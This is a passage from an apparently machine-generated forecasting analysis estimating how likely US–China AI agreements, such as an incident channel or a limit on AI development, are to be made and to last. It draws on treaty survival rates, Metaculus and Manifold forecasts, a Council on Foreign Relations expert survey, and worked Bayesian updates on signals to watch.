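| Equal weight to content and parties | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 92% | 84% |
| Mostly by parties | 20% | 10% | 0% | 70% | 90% | 81% |

These views of the channel are quite different, but they change its estimated chance of surviving five years by only three percentage points. Even putting all the weight on a single class gives an estimate between 89 and 95 per cent.

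Changing the outcome being forecast has a far larger effect. The middle forecast is 92 per cent that the channel legally survives for five years, and 29 per cent that Beijing answers in a crisis. Two forecasters who agree about every precedent could therefore differ by 63 points because they define "lasts" differently.

For a limit on AI development, the survival rate depends more on whether suspensions and expiries count as failures than on the weights. Without the testing treaties, five-year survival is 88 per cent if only withdrawals count as failures, 83 per cent if suspensions count too, and 74 per cent if every legal ending counts. The corresponding ten-year figures are 78, 68 and 55 per cent.

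Giving half the weight to the US–China agreements would raise the limit's five-year survival only from 83 to 86 per cent, and even that rise is misleading. The US–China agreements in the table have had no exits largely because they limit nothing, so they are weak evidence of how Beijing or Washington would treat a binding cap. For Deal B, it is hard to justify giving that class more than about a fifth of the weight, even though it is the only one with the same two parties as the deal.

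### Where the figures are weakest

The crisis rate rests on only five cases, so the next crisis will change it noticeably. Under the rule of succession, the rate will rise from 29 to 38 per cent if Beijing answers promptly and fall to 25 per cent if it doesn't. Another year without an exit would change the exit rate much less.

Most of the bilateral evidence also comes from one pair of governments, Washington and Moscow, which traded little with each other. The US–China AI dialogue, however, is part of trade consultations. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported after the Shenzhen summit that analysts saw new American chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to the truce. A tariff dispute could not have interrupted the launch notices between Washington and Moscow in the same way.

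In a study of alliances, Leeds and Savun found that a shift of more than 10 per cent in either ally's share of world power raised the hazard of the alliance ending early by 88 per cent. If the same were true of a US–China limit on AI, its exit rate would rise from 3.8 to 7.2 per cent a year, and its chance of lasting five years would fall from 83 to 70 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because rivals may react differently from allies to such a shift. AI itself could cause the shift if it gave one country a large economic or military advantage.

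The calculations also spread the channel's risk evenly over time, but more of it probably falls in 2029, when a new American president takes office, than in 2027 or 2028.

### Published forecasts

Most public forecasts about US–China AI agreements estimate the chance that the two countries will make one. To estimate the chance that they will make one and that it will survive, a forecaster would multiply that figure by the survival rates, as in the 6 per cent calculation above.

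The 9 per cent forecast of a limit before 2029 came from 144 forecasters, a fair number for such a specialized question. It predates the September summit, which was a good sign for cooperation in general but produced no limit, so there is little reason to raise the figure much.

An older question, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), opened on 12 March 2024 and covers treaties that control or monitor AI development. The forecast for 2025 resolved as "no". In August 2025 the forecasts were 17 per cent for 2030, 25 per cent for 2035 and 42 per cent for 2040. A month earlier they had been 19, 30 and 40 per cent (Metaculus). These figures are higher than 9 per cent partly because the question covers a longer period and includes treaties that only monitor AI. A broad convention could also count, whereas the 9 per cent question concerns an agreement between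 the two countries.

Only 22 people were forecasting the question in August 2025, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. A nearly identical Metaculus question had produced much higher probabilities that January. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asked whether the two countries would sign such a treaty, and its 19 forecasters gave 35 per cent for 2030, 59 per cent for 2035 and 71 per cent for 2040. Signing a treaty is easier than becoming a party to it, as SALT II and the nuclear test ban show, but that hardly explains a gap of 16 to 18 points for 2030. Trump's return to office in January 2025 may also have lowered expectations. With about 20 people on each question, a few forecasters joining or leaving could also have moved the result.

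For a multilateral comparison, in July 2026, 86 forecasters gave a 35 per cent chance that at least three G7 countries would take part in a new international AI safety organization before 2029, according to Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*. The question does not require China or the United States to join, so a "yes" would not mean that Deal C existed. The page lists possible American opposition to AI safety agreements as a key factor lowering the odds.

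Prediction markets add almost nothing so far. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) is a market on whether the official dialogue will produce a joint commitment to a specific technical test or evaluation framework by the end of 2027. In April 2026 it displayed 25 per cent, but nobody had traded on it, and the automated system that wrote the question put the chance at 7 per cent. The 7 per cent estimate is more useful because it comes with reasons, chiefly that governments agree on shared technical standards much less often than on general statements.

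The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong records, has no known published forecast of a US–China agreement. The closest question in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model.

A survey of foreign policy experts points in the same direction as Metaculus but gives no probability. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, collected 362 responses for the Council on Foreign Relations between 30 April and 16 June 2026. More respondents named a US–China agreement than any other catalyst for binding multilateral rules on AI. But more than 80 per cent expected AI governance to be closer to fragmented than coherent in 2035. A companion summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, calls the bilateral route "a dim prospect". The sample was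 84 per cent North American, so it is weak evidence of expectations in Beijing.

None of these forecasts covers how long an agreement would last or whether anyone would answer the incident channel. For those questions, there is no published alternative to the exit rates and the record of past crises.

### Evidence that should move the estimate

New evidence should change a forecast according to how much more likely that evidence is under one outcome than another. For example, there has been no report of the November round. If this silence is twice as likely when the project is stalling as when it is on track, the odds that the channel starts operating halve from 6.5 to 1 (87 per cent) to 3.25 to 1 (76 per cent). The chance that the channel legally exists in five years then falls from 79 to 70 per cent, and the chance of an answered call in a crisis falls from 23 to 20 per cent.

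The factor of two is a judgment, and a forecaster who thinks the officials met without publicizing it should use a smaller factor. Two more meetings on schedule would restore most of the lost confidence, particularly if one took place during a dispute over chips or tariffs.

A test message would be the clearest sign that the AI incident channel had started. The hotline between Washington and Moscow carried its first test message 71 days after the agreement was signed. Counting from the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the AI channel reached 71 days on 5 December 2026 with no test publicly known. A few more weeks without one would mean little, because the hotline needed only teletype machines and a cable, while the AI channel also needs a definition of an AI incident. A year without a test would be a bad sign, since the joint data centre in Moscow had stalled within about a year of the signing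 of its agreement and never opened.

However, successful hotline tests should barely change the forecast of whether leaders would respond in a crisis. Technicians in Washington and Moscow were exchanging hourly tests in 2013, but by 2024 the presidents were not using their line at all. Technicians can keep equipment working under almost any political conditions, so successful tests are about as likely whether or not leaders would respond to a real message.

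Staffing could matter more for the crisis forecast if duty officers could acknowledge an alert and exchange technical facts without political approval, because they would not have to wait for the party leadership to settle its position. An announcement that named only a ministry would justify a much smaller adjustment to the forecast.

The best evidence that a government would respond in a serious crisis would be a prompt answer during an ordinary dispute. If such an answer were three times as likely from a government that would respond in a crisis as from one that would not, the chance of a crisis response would rise from 29 to 55 per cent (odds of 2:5 to 6:5). Refusing a call or cancelling a scheduled meeting over an unrelated quarrel, both of which China did in 2022 and 2023, should lower the odds by a similar factor.

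An automatic renewal clause deserves little weight because it would mainly affect legal survival, which is already at 92 per cent for a working channel. INCSEA renewed automatically in 2023 even though its annual meetings had apparently stopped. A clause that required both governments to decide on renewal every few years would be more informative, because a decision to renew would show current support, but it would also create a date on which the agreement could lapse.

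For a limit on AI development, the main evidence to watch for is whether negotiations start at all. Agreement on what to count, such as chips or computing power, would justify raising the 9 per cent forecast, and a trial inspection of a data centre would justify raising it further. A serious accident might justify a larger increase than either. More than 70 per cent of respondents to Brandt and Segal's survey thought such an accident would make AI governance more coherent, while 53 per cent thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment it.
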